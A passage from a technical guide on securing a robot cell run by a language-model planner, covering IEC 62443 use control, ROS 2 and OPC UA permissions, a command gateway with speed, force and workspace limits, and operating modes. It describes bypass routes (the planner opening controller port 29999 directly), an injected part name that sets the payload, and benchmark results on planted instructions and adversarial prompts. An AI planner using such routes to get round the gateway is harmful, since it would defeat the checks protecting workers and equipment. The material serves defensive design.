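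The buyer should also check the model number on the certificate. The July announcement names the KR C5 controller platform, while the American press release, *KUKA Becomes First to Achieve Security Level 2 Certification for Robotics Industry* (2026), names the KR C5-2. These may well be the same certified product.

### ROS 2: a signed permission file for each program

ROS 2 is open-source software for building robot applications, and many research groups and some manufacturers use it between a planner and a robot controller. A ROS 2 program consists of one or more nodes, which communicate through topics, services and actions. Topics carry streams of messages, services answer single requests, and actions run longer tasks and report progress. "Pick part" would naturally be an action, and "read gripper state" would be a topic.

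ROS 2's security features are off by default, so any program on the same network can join, read every topic and send commands. When the integrator turns security on, each program gets a private key, a certificate and a signed permission file. The file lists the topics the program may publish or read and the services and actions it may use, and everything else can be refused by default. Other programs verify the certificate and the file before they exchange data with the program. The planner can't widen its permissions by editing the file, because the signature would no longer match.

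This is structured much like the permission table. The integrator can write one line for each of the planner's 15 commands and leave out the other nine. The file can include the service that sets the grip force and omit the one that sets the payload, provided a developer has created a separate service for each. ROS 2 therefore passes both tests only if the software behind it divides its functions finely enough.

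The permission file controls some standard functions only coarsely. Every node normally has a service for setting parameters, which takes a parameter's name and its new value. The file can allow or refuse the whole service but not individual parameters, so a planner with access can change any parameter that the node lets others write. Similarly, permission to send a trajectory to the arm covers every trajectory, because the file lists the names of communication channels and cannot limit the contents of a message.

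The nodes in one process also share a certificate and a permission file. If a developer runs the planner and a calibration tool in the same process, each gets the other's permissions. Changing a permission normally means signing a new file and restarting the program, so this method works better for the fixed role in the table than for permissions that last for one job step. The files are specific to DDS, the communication layer that most ROS 2 installations use, so an integrator who uses another layer has to check what replaces them.

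ROS 2 can add to the weak access control of a Universal Robots controller. According to ROS's *Dashboard client*, the driver for these robots offers Dashboard commands as separate named services, for example to upload a program or read the operational mode. With ROS 2 security on, the planner's permission file can include the "play" service and omit "load". The robot itself still can't enforce this limit, because the driver connects to its ports without a login. If the planner runs on the same PC as the driver, it may be able to open port 29999 directly and bypass its permission file.

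The integrator can close that route by giving the driver its own computer and setting the robot to accept connections only from that computer's address. The planner then has to go through ROS 2. An assessor should look at the whole path from planner to motor, because either product alone would leave a gap.

### OPC UA: permissions on each variable and method

OPC UA is an industrial communication standard maintained by the OPC Foundation, an industry association. A device or program acting as a server presents its data as variables and its functions as methods that other programs can call. Several robot manufacturers, including ABB and KUKA, offer OPC UA servers for their controllers.

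An OPC UA client can present a certificate for its software while its user logs in separately with a password, a certificate or a token. The software certificate could identify the planner, and the user login could identify the operator who typed the request. The server can then allow only what both are permitted to do, if its developer has built it to do so. Roles help with this because an administrator can restrict a role to particular client applications. A technician could have the "engineer" role when using the commissioning tool but not when working through the planner.

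An OPC UA server can store which roles may read or write each variable and which may call each method. The example cell's software could become such a server, with a role named "planner". That role would have permission to read the variables that the 8 state-reading commands use and to call the 7 methods that perform the task, and it would have no other permissions.

The standard also handles the second test well. If the server presents each of the 400 controller parameters as its own variable, the integrator can let the planner write the grip force but not the payload. A supplier can defeat this restriction by offering a single "write parameter" method that takes the parameter's name as an argument, because permission to call a method applies whatever arguments are passed.

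Many of these features are optional. A server can conform to OPC UA without letting the owner set permissions for each variable, and it may accept anonymous clients. The phrase "supports OPC UA" in a brochure is therefore weak evidence that a server has these features. The buyer should ask whether the owner can create roles and assign call permission for each method, and which methods the server has. Some servers let clients read the robot's state but offer few or no commands, which would suit a monitoring program better than a planner.

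### Reading suppliers' conformity statements

Suppliers of industrial products sometimes publish statements of how they meet each clause of part 4-2. Three of these statements show how far products near a robot cell implement use control, but none covers a robot controller. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR* covers supervisory control software from Siemens. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-2* covers the industrial Linux platform that Bureau Veritas assessed. SEW-Eurodrive's statement covers a drive at SL 1.

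| CR 2.1 clause | Starts at | WinCC OA | CIP | SEW-Eurodrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | SL 1 | "Component" | Supported, but needs application support | Measures M1 and M3 at system level |
| RE 1, all users | SL 2 | "Component" | Supported, but needs application support | "o" |
| RE 2, roles | SL 2 | "Component" | Supported, but needs application support | "o" |
| RE 3, supervisor override | SL 3 | "Fail" | Supported, but needs application support | "o" |
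| RE 4, dual approval | SL 4 | "Fail" | Not supported | "o" |

The suppliers use different terms, so a reader has to know what each one means before comparing them. WinCC OA's "Component" most likely means that the software itself meets the clause, because the statement marks another entry "System" and notes that the wider system can meet that requirement but WinCC OA alone cannot. If so, WinCC OA enforces permissions for software users and fails two requirements, both only at levels above SL 2.

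WinCC OA's results don't follow the order of the security levels, though. It fails the limit on concurrent sessions, which is required from SL 3, but has the verdict "Component" for recording which software process took an action, a requirement that starts at SL 4. An integrator who needs a particular function should therefore check the clause for that function rather than rely on the overall level.

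CIP's table has one column for what the platform supports and another for what still needs work in the application. RE 1 is marked "true" in both. The platform's support consists of a package for access control lists, and the recommended test covers permissions on files and directories, so the cell's software must still check robot commands. CIP states that the application must implement supervisor override. Read alone, the "supported" column would make the platform look almost complete at SL 3 for this requirement.

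SEW-Eurodrive's "o" probably means that SL 1 requires no measure, but it is easy to misread as a pass. The same mark appears beside the mobile code clause with the explanation that the product uses no mobile code, so it can't simply mean "met". A buyer who needs SL 2 has to ask the supplier whether the drive can refuse a command from a program.

### How the products compare

None of the products with published access rules lets an integrator give one program a narrower range of values than another. ABB, ROS 2 and OPC UA can block the planner from using the command "move arm to position", but if they allow the command, they allow it for every position the robot itself accepts. Limiting values for a particular user requires additional software, usually a command gateway. The last two columns give the results of the two tests.

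| Product | How a program connects | How the product identifies it | Smallest unit it can refuse to one program | Run programs but not load them | Set grip force but not payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots, PolyScope 5 | Network ports on the controller | By network address | All access, by address | No | No |
| ABB | Robot Web Services or PC SDK | By user account | A grant, covering related operations | Yes | Not with grants alone |
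| KUKA iiQKA.OS2 | Ask KUKA | Ask KUKA | Ask KUKA | Ask KUKA | Ask KUKA |
| ROS 2 with security on | Topics, services and actions | By certificate, one per process | A topic, service or action | Yes, if each has its own service | Yes, if each has its own service |
| OPC UA with roles | Client session with a server | By application certificate and user login | A variable or method | Yes, if each has its own method | Yes, if each has its own variable |

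## Checking parameter values and generated programs before they reach the robot

The permission table lets the example cell's planner use "move arm to position", but none of the robot products with published access rules can limit speed for the planner alone. Authorization under SR 2.1 determines only whether the planner may use a command, and the speed, force and target position are sent with the command as data. In Manditereza's machining example, an agent may have permission to set a spindle's speed, but a command for 15,000 revolutions per minute during a tool change is still dangerous.

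A strict assessor could argue that least privilege applies to parameter values, since a planner that needs 500 mm/s does not need 800 mm/s. CENELEC's draft allows this reading because it accepts rule-based policies, and a rule can include a numeric limit. However, neither the draft nor the published text requires such limits, so a controller that allows the command at any speed can still pass.

### How far input validation goes

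CR 3.5 (input validation) is the requirement that deals with values. It belongs to FR 3 (system integrity) and has no enhancements, so its wording is the same from SL 1 to SL 4. CENELEC advises checking the syntax, length and meaning of input for faults such as out-of-range values, invalid characters and incomplete data.

The range here is the valid range for the type of field. Suppose the arm can move its tool at up to 2,000 mm/s, but one planner in one cell is limited to 500 mm/s. A controller that rejects "fast", -50 and 5,000 has validated the speed field, but it will still accept 800 from that planner because 800 is a valid speed for the robot. The robot's manufacturer could not have known about the planner's limit.

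The two editions also cover different input. The 2019 text covers input that controls the process or directly affects what the component does, which includes every motion command. But its guidance excludes human error, such as typing a valid whole number outside the expected range. A planner's mistaken speed of 800 mm/s resembles that error, although no human made it, so a supplier could argue either way about whether the requirement applies. The draft drops this exclusion but covers only input that can affect the component's security. An arm moving at 800 mm/s can wreck a fixture without affecting the controller's security, so the draft might not cover that command.

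MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) comes closer to what a robot cell needs. It recommends that the field controller's own program keep values within their intended operational ranges. If a value is invalid, the program should use a predetermined safe value or go to a safe state, and raise an alert. MITRE maps this advice to CR 3.5, but that clause is looser, so an integrator who wants operational ranges enforced should write the numbers into the cell's specification and not just cite CR 3.5.

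CENELEC describes the aim of CR 3.5 as preventing misinterpretation, for example when a component treats data as instructions. This could happen if the cell's software builds a line of robot code by pasting in a part name from the planner. A name that contains a closing bracket and a second instruction could set the payload, even though the planner has no permission for "set payload". To prevent this, the software should accept only part names from a fixed list.

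### Supplying what the controller lacks

The integrator can put the missing checks in a command gateway between the planner and the robot controller. In the 2019 edition of part 4-2, this is a compensating countermeasure. CENELEC's draft renames these countermeasures "supporting measures" and defines them as functions and procedures that the product's environment provides. If a component needs such a measure to meet a requirement, its documentation must describe the measure.

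Some clauses in the draft, including CR 1.2 on identifying software, explicitly allow a supporting measure to meet the requirement on its own, but CR 2.1 RE 1 and CR 3.5 do not. A supplier that uses a gateway to meet those two therefore relies on the general provision, and a buyer should expect to find the gateway in the product's documentation.

The parts of the standard differ on whether a compensating countermeasure, such as a gateway, raises the controller's own security level. *Terminology in IEC 62443*, a comparison of the wording, finds that parts 2-2, 3-2 and 3-3 all measure a capability level without compensating countermeasures, while part 4-2 describes them as a way to satisfy its requirements. Part 4-2 is also inconsistent with itself. According to BIS's *IS/IEC 62443-4-2*, a synopsis from the Indian standards body, the intent of part 4-2 is for components to reach a level without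 these countermeasures.

For an integrator, the safer reading is that the gateway raises the security level the cell achieves but not the controller's capability level. A controller with a capability level of 1 for use control can then serve in the example cell's SL 2 zone. If the owner later moves the controller to a cell without a gateway, it loses the gateway's protection.

The gateway is also a component itself, so it has to authenticate the planner, log its own decisions and protect its rules. CR 3.4 in the draft applies to the file that contains those rules and requires integrity checks from SL 1 and authenticity checks from SL 2. The planner's account should have no write access to the file in any case.

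### The example cell's gateway

The cell's software currently checks the permission table on the same industrial PC that runs the planner. The integrator moves this software to a separate small computer and adds the value checks there, so a break-in on the planner's PC does not automatically expose the rules. The robot controller accepts connections only from the new computer.

| Value | Limit | Reason |
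|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | At most 500 mm/s | The arm can stop within 125 mm |
| Acceleration | Always 1,000 mm/s², set by the gateway | The planner has no need to choose it |
| Gripper force | 20 to 60 N | Less may drop a part, and more may bend it |
| Tool position | A box 1.2 m long, 0.8 m deep and 0.6 m high | It contains the bin, the fixture and the tray for rejected parts |

The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 500² ÷ 2,000, assuming the arm brakes as hard as it accelerates.

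For each command, the gateway works through these steps:

1. Verify the planner's certificate.
2. Look up the command in the permission table.
3. Check that every field is present and has the right type and unit.
4. Compare each value with its limits.
5. Predict the tool's path and check that it stays inside the box.
6. Log the decision, then forward the command or refuse it with a reason.

A check is safer if it specifies which values to accept rather than which to refuse. Many programming languages have a special value called "not a number", which a failed calculation can produce, and ordinary greater-than and less-than comparisons with it are false. A rule written as "refuse if the speed is above 500" therefore lets this value through, but "accept only if the speed is between 10 and 500" stops it. The lower limit also catches mistakes with units. If the planner works in metres per second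 and sends 0.4 to an arm that expects millimetres per second, the arm would otherwise move at only 0.4 millimetres per second.

Three requests show how the steps work. Positions are in millimetres from one corner of the box, measured along its length, across its width and upward. The arm stands at the middle of one long side, at (600, 0).

The planner requests a straight move at 400 mm/s to carry a tangled part from (300, 200, 300) to (900, 650, 300). The speed is below the limit. The start and end points are both inside the box, so the straight path between them is too. The gateway adds the acceleration and forwards the command.

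If the planner requests the same move at 800 mm/s, the gateway refuses it and returns the reason "speed 800 exceeds limit 500". Compared with moving at the limit, the higher speed would have saved about a quarter of a second over the 750 mm and increased the stopping distance from 125 mm to 320 mm.

A joint move can take the tool outside the box even when it starts and ends inside. In a joint move, the controller turns each joint directly to its final angle, so the tool usually follows a curve. The planner asks for a joint move from (200, 750, 300) to (1000, 750, 300) at 30 degrees per second. Both points are inside the box and 850 mm from the axis of the arm's base (√(400² + 750²)). Only the base has to turn, so the tool follows an arc of that radius at about 445 mm/s, which is within the speed limit. But halfway through the move, the tool is 50 mm outside the box, where the camera post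 stands. It spends about 70 percent of the move outside. A gateway that checked only the end point would have accepted this request.

The gateway needs the arm's geometry and current joint angles to catch the arc. It can calculate the tool's position every 10 mm, or at about 84 points for this move. The integrator can instead refuse all joint moves from the planner, which makes the path much easier to check. That is the better choice here because the planner needs "move arm to position" only for tangled parts, and it can repeat the request as a straight move, which stays inside the box.

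Even a correct path check follows only a single point on the gripper, so a bracket that sticks out 150 mm can cross the boundary while that point is still inside. To prevent this, the integrator can shrink the box by the length of the longest part. The fixture also stands inside the box, and a straight path can run through it, so the fixture needs its own smaller forbidden box, which only the tested skills may enter.

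The range for gripper force has a similar weakness. Two fingers that hold a part by friction can lift a mass of about 2μF ÷ (g + a), where μ is the friction coefficient, F is the force of each finger, g is gravity and a is the upward acceleration. With a coefficient of 0.3, a force of 60 N holds 3.3 kg, but 20 N holds only 1.1 kg. A request for 20 N is within the range but would drop a 3 kg part. The gateway should set the minimum force according to the part type in the job, or to 60 N if the type is unknown.

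These calculations take very little time. *AEROS* (2026) describes a permission check for robot skills and reports that each check took less than 0.01 milliseconds and that all 1,800 test decisions were correct. The tests repeated each of 18 kinds of request 100 times. Because fixed rules give the same answer every time, the correct decisions show little more than that the developers implemented the rules correctly. Predicting a path takes longer than looking up a permission, but still far less time than a two-second move.

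### Refusing a value or replacing it

The gateway could change 800 mm/s to 500 mm/s and forward the command instead of refusing it, which engineers call clamping. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for robots, which allows a request, modifies it, denies it or passes it to a person.

Clamping works reasonably well for the speed of a single move, because the slower arm follows the same path and ends in the same place, but it works badly for positions and forces. If the planner commands a point 100 mm outside the box and the gateway moves it to the boundary, the planner may open the gripper there and drop the part 100 mm from where it should be. If the gateway reduces a force from 80 N to 60 N, a part that needs 80 N may slip.

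Limiting only one component of a streamed velocity can change the arm's direction. Suppose the planner sends 600 mm/s along the box and 300 mm/s across it, and the speed limit is 500 mm/s. If the gateway cuts only the 600 to 500, the arm moves more than 4 degrees off the intended direction. Scaling both components by the same factor, to about 447 and 224 mm/s, keeps the direction and reduces the total speed to 500 mm/s.

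The example gateway rejects any value outside the limits. An integrator who prefers to clamp speeds should log both the requested and the actual value, and return the actual value to the planner. Otherwise, nobody will notice that the planner keeps requesting speeds outside the limits.

Refusing commands can also cause problems, because a planner may not react sensibly. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) tested a gateway between language models and robots that run ROS 2. The gateway refuses commands above a speed limit and returns the reason so that the model can replan. In 19 percent of failed tasks, the model kept resending the blocked command unchanged. The share was 4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. ROSClaw had no way to break such a loop. The example gateway could end the job and call the operator after three refusals in a row.

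Telling the planner its limits in advance reduces how often its commands are blocked. Cardenas and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 prompts such as "maximum speed, no limits". When the limits were hidden from the model, 12 percent of these prompts led to at least one blocked command, compared with 9 percent when its instructions included the limits. In ROSA, another framework for controlling robots with language models, the share fell from 22 to 14 percent. Enforcement was the same in every case, so the instructions only saved time.

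Refusals can even help the planner finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes a software benchmark in which checks before tool calls raised the task completion rate, because some of the blocked actions would have corrupted data beyond recovery. A comparable error in the cell would be dropping a bracket behind the fixture, where the arm cannot reach it.

### A fresh check for each request and no other route

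The gateway must check every move, even if it has approved the same target before. The joint move to (1000, 750, 300) leaves the box when the arm starts at the far end, but not when it starts a few centimetres away. The result also depends on the tool settings and on what the gripper is holding. If the planner sends several moves together, the gateway should hold each one until the arm has finished the previous move, then check it from the arm's actual position.

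Old requests should expire. Manditereza recommends that every command carry a time limit and uses 300 seconds in an example. That limit is too long for a robot arm, because a technician can move a fixture in less than five minutes. A few seconds would be enough for the example cell.

Conditions can also change during a move. Qin and colleagues simulated violations that began after the robot had started to act. Systems that checked only beforehand detected none of them, while a system that kept monitoring detected 61.3 percent. That percentage mostly reflects the simulation's settings, which gave the detectors an average sensitivity of 60 percent. The result is a good reason to monitor moves, but it doesn't show how well monitoring would work on a real arm. The example gateway can read the arm's position during each move and send "stop" if the arm strays from the predicted path, but the safety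 controller remains responsible for protecting people.

These checks are useless if the planner can reach the controller another way. Qin and colleagues prove that no command in their design can skip the check, but they assume that the robot accepts commands only from the checking layer. An audit of 240,000 simulated decisions found no bypass. The rules must also be correct, because a command can be checked and still be wrongly approved. This apparently happened to some unauthorized actions, since the system stopped only 96.2 percent of them.

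In a real cell, the integrator has to make that assumption true by blocking the planner's PC from every controller port and keeping the gateway's key off that PC. The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside ROS 2, where a speed limit on one topic achieves little if the planner can move the robot through another. Cardenas and colleagues therefore listed the permitted topics and actions, and switched off service calls and parameter writes. In tests, between 9 and 43 percent of adversarial prompts, depending on the model, then produced at least one command that broke ROSClaw's rules, and ROSClaw blocked every such command.

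ROSClaw's speed limit covered only direct velocity commands. When a model sent a destination to the robot's navigation software, ROSClaw restricted and logged the request, but the navigation software set the speed. The example gateway's speed limit likewise does not cover skills such as "pick part", whose speed an engineer has already fixed.

### Privilege rules for agents' tool calls

Outside robotics, some systems apply least privilege to the values in an AI agent's commands as well as to the commands themselves. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one for agents that call software tools, for example to send an email or make a payment. The system checks every tool call against a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum or a list of accepted values. Rules that forbid a call take priority over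 rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it returns the reason to the agent and lets it try something else.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Planted text could influence those proposals, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, to compare the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow any call that the old ones refused, the change needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. In one benchmark, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

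That benchmark, AgentDojo, hides instructions in emails, web pages and other data to redirect the agent. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. In both tests, Shi and colleagues approved every proposed change automatically, to imitate a careless user. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo when a person reviewed the changes, or on ASB when people wrote the rules by hand.

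Much of this design also applies to a robot. An integrator could write the speed limit, the force range and the box almost word for word as Progent rules, and those rules would block the request for 800 mm/s. They would allow the joint move, however, because a rule can refer only to the arguments of the call, and the arc depends on where the arm starts. A robot gateway therefore needs rules that also use the state of the cell.

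The solver would help maintain the rule file. If a technician shrank the box and raised the speed limit from 500 to 600 in the same edit, the solver would report that the new file permits something the old one prohibited. The cell could then keep the old rules until the responsible engineer approves the change.

A language model should not write the cell's basic limits, because they depend on measurements of the fixture, the gripper and the parts. Progent supports fixed rules that a person writes and that the rules for a single task cannot loosen. The integrator should write the limits as fixed rules that prohibit calls, such as "forbid speeds above 500", because Progent does not check the narrower task rules if a fixed rule allows a call outright. A model could then safely tighten the limits for one job, for example by allowing only compartments 3 and 4.

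*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that writing those rules by hand is error-prone. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, and that an agent's built-in tools can bypass it when it runs as a separate proxy. Neither benchmark involved a physical machine, so the low attack rates support this type of rule but don't predict the rates in a robot cell.

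### Programs that the planner writes

When a planner writes programs, the gateway receives a whole program instead of one command. A generated program that starts as soon as it arrives is mobile code, because nobody explicitly installs it. If the cell's software stores every program from the planner and starts it without anyone deciding to, an assessor can hardly call that explicit installation either.

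The definition of mobile code may also cover single commands. A Universal Robots controller can receive a single motion command as a line of script, through the same port as a long program, so an assessor could reasonably apply the mobile code requirement to both.

From SL 1, SR 2.4 requires the system to be able to restrict mobile code, for example by blocking it, authenticating and authorizing its origin, or limiting its transfer. An enhancement that starts at SL 3 adds an integrity check before the code runs. CENELEC's draft of CR 2.4 requires more of components. From SL 1, a component must be able to control whether mobile code runs and who may transfer it, and to make execution depend on an integrity check. From SL 2, it must also be able to check the code's authenticity.

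An integrity check confirms that nobody has changed the program, and an authenticity check confirms who sent it, but neither checks what the program will do. Suppose the planner writes a program to lay twenty brackets in a row, starting 100 mm from the end of the box and moving 50 mm further in for each one, but uses a minus sign instead of a plus. The third bracket lands on the edge of the box and the fourth 50 mm outside it. The program passes both checks because it carries the planner's valid signature and nobody has altered it. A gateway that scanned the text for out-of-range numbers would also miss the error, because the only numbers in the program are 100, 50 and 20, which are all within range.

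Signature checks were more informative when engineers wrote the programs, because a signature usually meant that a competent person had tested the code. The integrator can restore some of that meaning by configuring the controller to accept only programs signed by the gateway, and the gateway to sign only programs that have passed its other checks. The planner's own signature is then enough for the gateway to accept a program for checking, but not for the controller to run it.

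The example cell avoids this problem because its permission table doesn't allow "load program". CENELEC accepts this approach, since its guidance lists disallowing mobile code, in the component or at system level, as an example of a restriction. Other owners want generated programs, for example because they make small batches and can't afford an engineer for every new part. They have three main ways to limit what a program can do.

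| Approach | What the planner writes | What the gateway can establish before the start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed skills | A list of skill calls | Every call and value is permitted | An engineer has to write each new skill |
| Restricted language | Skill calls with counted loops and simple conditions | The program ends, and it contains only permitted calls | Some useful programs are impossible |
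| Simulation | A program in any language | The program stayed within the limits in the simulated runs | The real cell may differ from the model |

With fixed skills, the planner sends data rather than code, so the mobile code requirement does not apply to its output. The gateway checks each call as it arrives. This is the easiest approach to assess.

A restricted language adds loops and conditions but leaves out anything that would make programs hard to predict. It might limit every loop to 20 repeats, allow only positions that an engineer has named, and have no instructions for parameters, files or the network. A loop of 20 repeats with three skill calls each produces at most 60 calls, so the gateway can calculate the longest possible job before the robot moves. The program with the wrong sign could not be written in this language, because that program calculates its own positions.

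A general-purpose language such as Python offers no such assurance. No tool can predict the behaviour of every program in such a language, although tools can find many common faults. Compliance checks have a similar limit. *IEC 62443 mapping (industrial cybersecurity)*, the documentation of a tool that analyses programs for industrial controllers, warns that most requirements in part 4-2 concern behaviour at run time, which the source code does not reveal.

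Simulation gets around this by running the program against a model of the cell and recording where the arm goes. It would reveal the misplaced fourth bracket before the real arm moved. If each bracket takes 15 seconds, a job of twenty takes five minutes, which a simulator running at 50 times normal speed can cover in six seconds. But the result holds only for the simulated conditions. A program that reads the camera may work correctly when every bracket lies flat, then take an untested branch when two are tangled. The gateway should simulate several arrangements of brackets in the bin, including bad ones.

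The integrity check is most useful between simulation and execution. The gateway can store a fingerprint of the program it simulated and refuse to start any program whose fingerprint differs. Otherwise, the planner could revise the program after simulation and run code that has not been simulated.

It is better to run the generated program on a separate computer that can reach only the gateway than inside the robot controller. If the program runs in the controller, the gateway can inspect it once but has no control over the individual moves that follow. On a separate computer, the program has to send each robot command through the usual checks, so the faulty program would stop at the fourth bracket even if nobody had simulated it. A bad program can still waste three brackets, but it cannot move the arm outside the box. The mobile code requirement then applies to the separate computer instead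 of the robot controller.

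## Operating modes, human approval and override

The command gateway's rules for the example cell suit normal production, when nobody is near the arm. If a technician steps in to free a jammed bracket, a 400 mm/s move that the gateway would usually forward could injure them. The commands the planner may send must therefore depend on the robot's operating mode, which determines who may move the robot and how fast.

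### The modes in ISO 10218

New editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete cell. Both add cybersecurity requirements, and Part 1 also has new requirements on modes.

*ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists three modes. The last column of the table is a suggestion for the example cell.

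| Mode | Typical use | Who starts motion | What the planner may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Production | The robot's program, or the planner through the gateway | All 15 permitted commands |
| Manual reduced speed | Teaching positions and clearing jams, at up to 250 mm/s | A person holding the pendant | The 8 read commands and "stop" |
| Manual high speed | Testing a program at more than 250 mm/s | A person holding the pendant | The 8 read commands and "stop" |

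Manufacturers' manuals may use other names for these modes. Manual reduced speed is also known as T1 or teach, according to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA. In both manual modes, the person holds an enabling switch in its middle position while the robot moves. Releasing the switch or squeezing it harder stops the robot.

The gateway can read the mode from the controller and reject the planner's motion commands in both manual modes. The controller should reject them too, because somebody may turn the switch just after the gateway reads the mode.

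ANSI also describes a robot's modes as teach, play and remote, which mixes two settings. Part 2 of the ISO standard covers modes and local or remote control in separate clauses. The mode determines how the robot may move, and the local or remote setting determines where its commands come from. A planner needs the robot to accept remote commands but does not need permission to change the mode.

Part 1 also lists single-point-of-control as a safety function, meaning that only one source at a time can start motion. A command from the gateway should therefore have no effect while the technician's pendant has control. IDEC, a manufacturer of industrial switches, says the section on local control, remote control and single-point-of-control is new in Part 2.

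ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* defines a pendant as a hand-held control station that can activate functions. A hand-held device that only displays parameters does not count as a control station. If an operator can start a job from a tablet running the planner's chat window, an assessor could reasonably apply the requirements for pendants to the tablet.

### Who may select the mode

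According to ANSI, the mode selector should lock in each position, and each position should allow only one mode. A key switch is the usual example, but the manufacturer may use another method that restricts certain functions, such as access codes.

A key switch shows that someone with the key was at the robot, unless the key is left in the switch. A code typed on the pendant gives similar assurance if it works only there. If the controller also accepts the code over the network, anyone who knows it can change the mode from another room, and an operator may eventually give it to the planner by typing it into the chat window.

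A remote request gives the least assurance because the sender may not be able to see the robot. Universal Robots' network command for setting the operational mode has this weakness. The planner can still send a message requesting help, such as "bracket jammed in fixture, please switch to manual", and leave a person to change the mode.

European machinery law also covers mode selection. A table in ISO (2025), the European edition of Part 1, links the law's headings on mode selection and starting to the standard's clauses on modes, automatic operation and restart.

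### Three decisions to keep from the planner

The planner should have no permission to select the mode, change the safety configuration or reset the robot after a protective stop.

Suppose a technician is working in manual reduced-speed mode with one hand 500 mm from the gripper. The gripper would take two seconds to reach the hand at 250 mm/s, but only a quarter of a second at the arm's full speed of 2,000 mm/s. Switching to automatic would remove both the low speed limit and the enabling switch's protection. Switching to manual can also be dangerous, because many cells suspend some safeguards in that mode so that a technician can stand beside the arm.

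The planner must not be able to edit the safety configuration, because the configuration has to withstand the planner's mistakes. Both parts of ISO 10218 have a clause on setting the parameters of safety functions. They also have separate clauses on the payload and the tool centre point, which the permission table already keeps from the planner.

A reset is a person's confirmation that the cell is empty. The laser scanner may report the floor clear again even though the person who triggered it has climbed onto the fixture table, so somebody with a view of the whole cell has to check. The planner in the example cell cannot do this because its only camera points down into the bin.

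Even with a better camera, a language model could misjudge whether a cell is empty. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued in December 2025, advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, meaning systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies' reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible information. Their guidance is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure, so it may not cover a factory that makes brackets, but a language model can make the same mistake in any industry.

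The advice still allows the planner to do ordinary work such as choosing which bracket to pick, which is not a safety decision if the safety controller protects people whatever the planner chooses. Deciding that nobody is standing behind the fixture is clearly a safety decision.

### Restarting when nobody is there

Night shifts are the best argument for an exception. Suppose a scrap of foil blows past the scanner at 1 a.m. and stops the arm, and nobody arrives until 6. At 15 seconds per bracket, the cell makes 1,200 fewer brackets. Calling someone in is expensive, and a tired person may press the reset button without looking. Safety-rated sensors that cover the whole cell might well do the check better.

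Robot safety practice already accepts part of this argument. In some collaborative applications, the robot stops when a person comes close and continues once the person has moved away, without a manual reset. The safety functions make that decision, though, and not the software that plans the task. An unattended restart should work the same way and meet these conditions:

- Safety-rated sensors cover every place where a person could be, including behind the fixture.
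- Fences and locked doors keep people out for the whole unattended shift.
- The safety controller decides whether the cell is empty, and the planner may at most request a restart.
- The cause was a brief scanner interruption, and not an emergency stop, a collision or a fault in the safety system.
- A horn and a light give a warning, and the arm runs its first cycle slowly.
- A second stop within an hour waits for a person.
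- The owner's risk assessment covers the whole arrangement.

The example cell fails the first condition because its scanner monitors only the floor. A cell that meets all seven conditions hardly needs a planner for the restart, since fixed logic in the safety controller can do it. The planner could still help decide whether the job should continue, for example by checking whether the gripper is holding a part.

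### Anyone may stop the robot, but not everyone may resume

IEC (2013) places the rule on supporting essential functions in clause 4.2 of part 3-3, before any of the numbered requirements. CENELEC applies the rule to authentication in its draft for components, calling it essential that identification and authentication do not prevent local emergency actions. The draft also advises against automatic lockouts where operators may have to respond immediately.

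In the example cell, the gateway should therefore accept "stop" from any sender and check authorization only when someone wants to resume. The gateway normally verifies the planner's certificate before anything else, so "stop" has to skip that step. Otherwise, a planner whose certificate had just expired could detect a bracket falling into the fixture and be unable to stop the arm. Session limits, login lockouts and logging failures should not block "stop" either. The gateway can record the sender afterwards.

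A reasonable objection is that keeping equipment available is also an essential function, and an attacker who sends "stop" every minute could leave the cell idle all night. But ignoring a genuine stop request could do more harm than a night of lost production. The integrator can reduce the risk of malicious stops by letting only the computers that need the gateway connect to it. If one of them keeps sending stops, a technician can disconnect it.

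Stopping the robot must not create a hazard. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, explains that the "normal stop" in the 2025 editions should stop the robot safely, for example without unintentionally releasing the load, and should discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday stops. The planner's stop command should trigger a normal stop. It cannot replace the emergency stop button or the safety controller, because it depends on a network and ordinary software.

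Who may resume depends on what stopped the robot:

| Cause of the stop | Who may allow motion again | What the planner may do |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own "stop" | The planner, if its job is still valid and nobody else has stopped the robot | Send the next command |
| An operator's stop | An operator or technician | Ask to continue |
| The gateway, after a path deviation or three refusals | An operator who has read the reason | Report what it was trying to do |
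| A protective stop | A person who can see the whole cell resets it, then an operator resumes the job | Wait |
| An emergency stop | A person at the cell who has found the cause | Wait |

A reset should permit motion but not start it. If the gateway still holds commands from before the stop, the arm could move as soon as somebody presses the reset button. The gateway should therefore delete waiting commands at every stop and make the planner start again from the arm's actual position.

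### Supervisor override

Supervisor override (RE 3) is required only from SL 3, so the example cell, with a target of SL 2, does not need it. It could still be useful if a bracket wedged behind the clamp, inside the small forbidden box around the fixture, where the gateway blocks "move arm to position". A supervisor could then lift that limit for ten minutes or three moves, whichever comes first.

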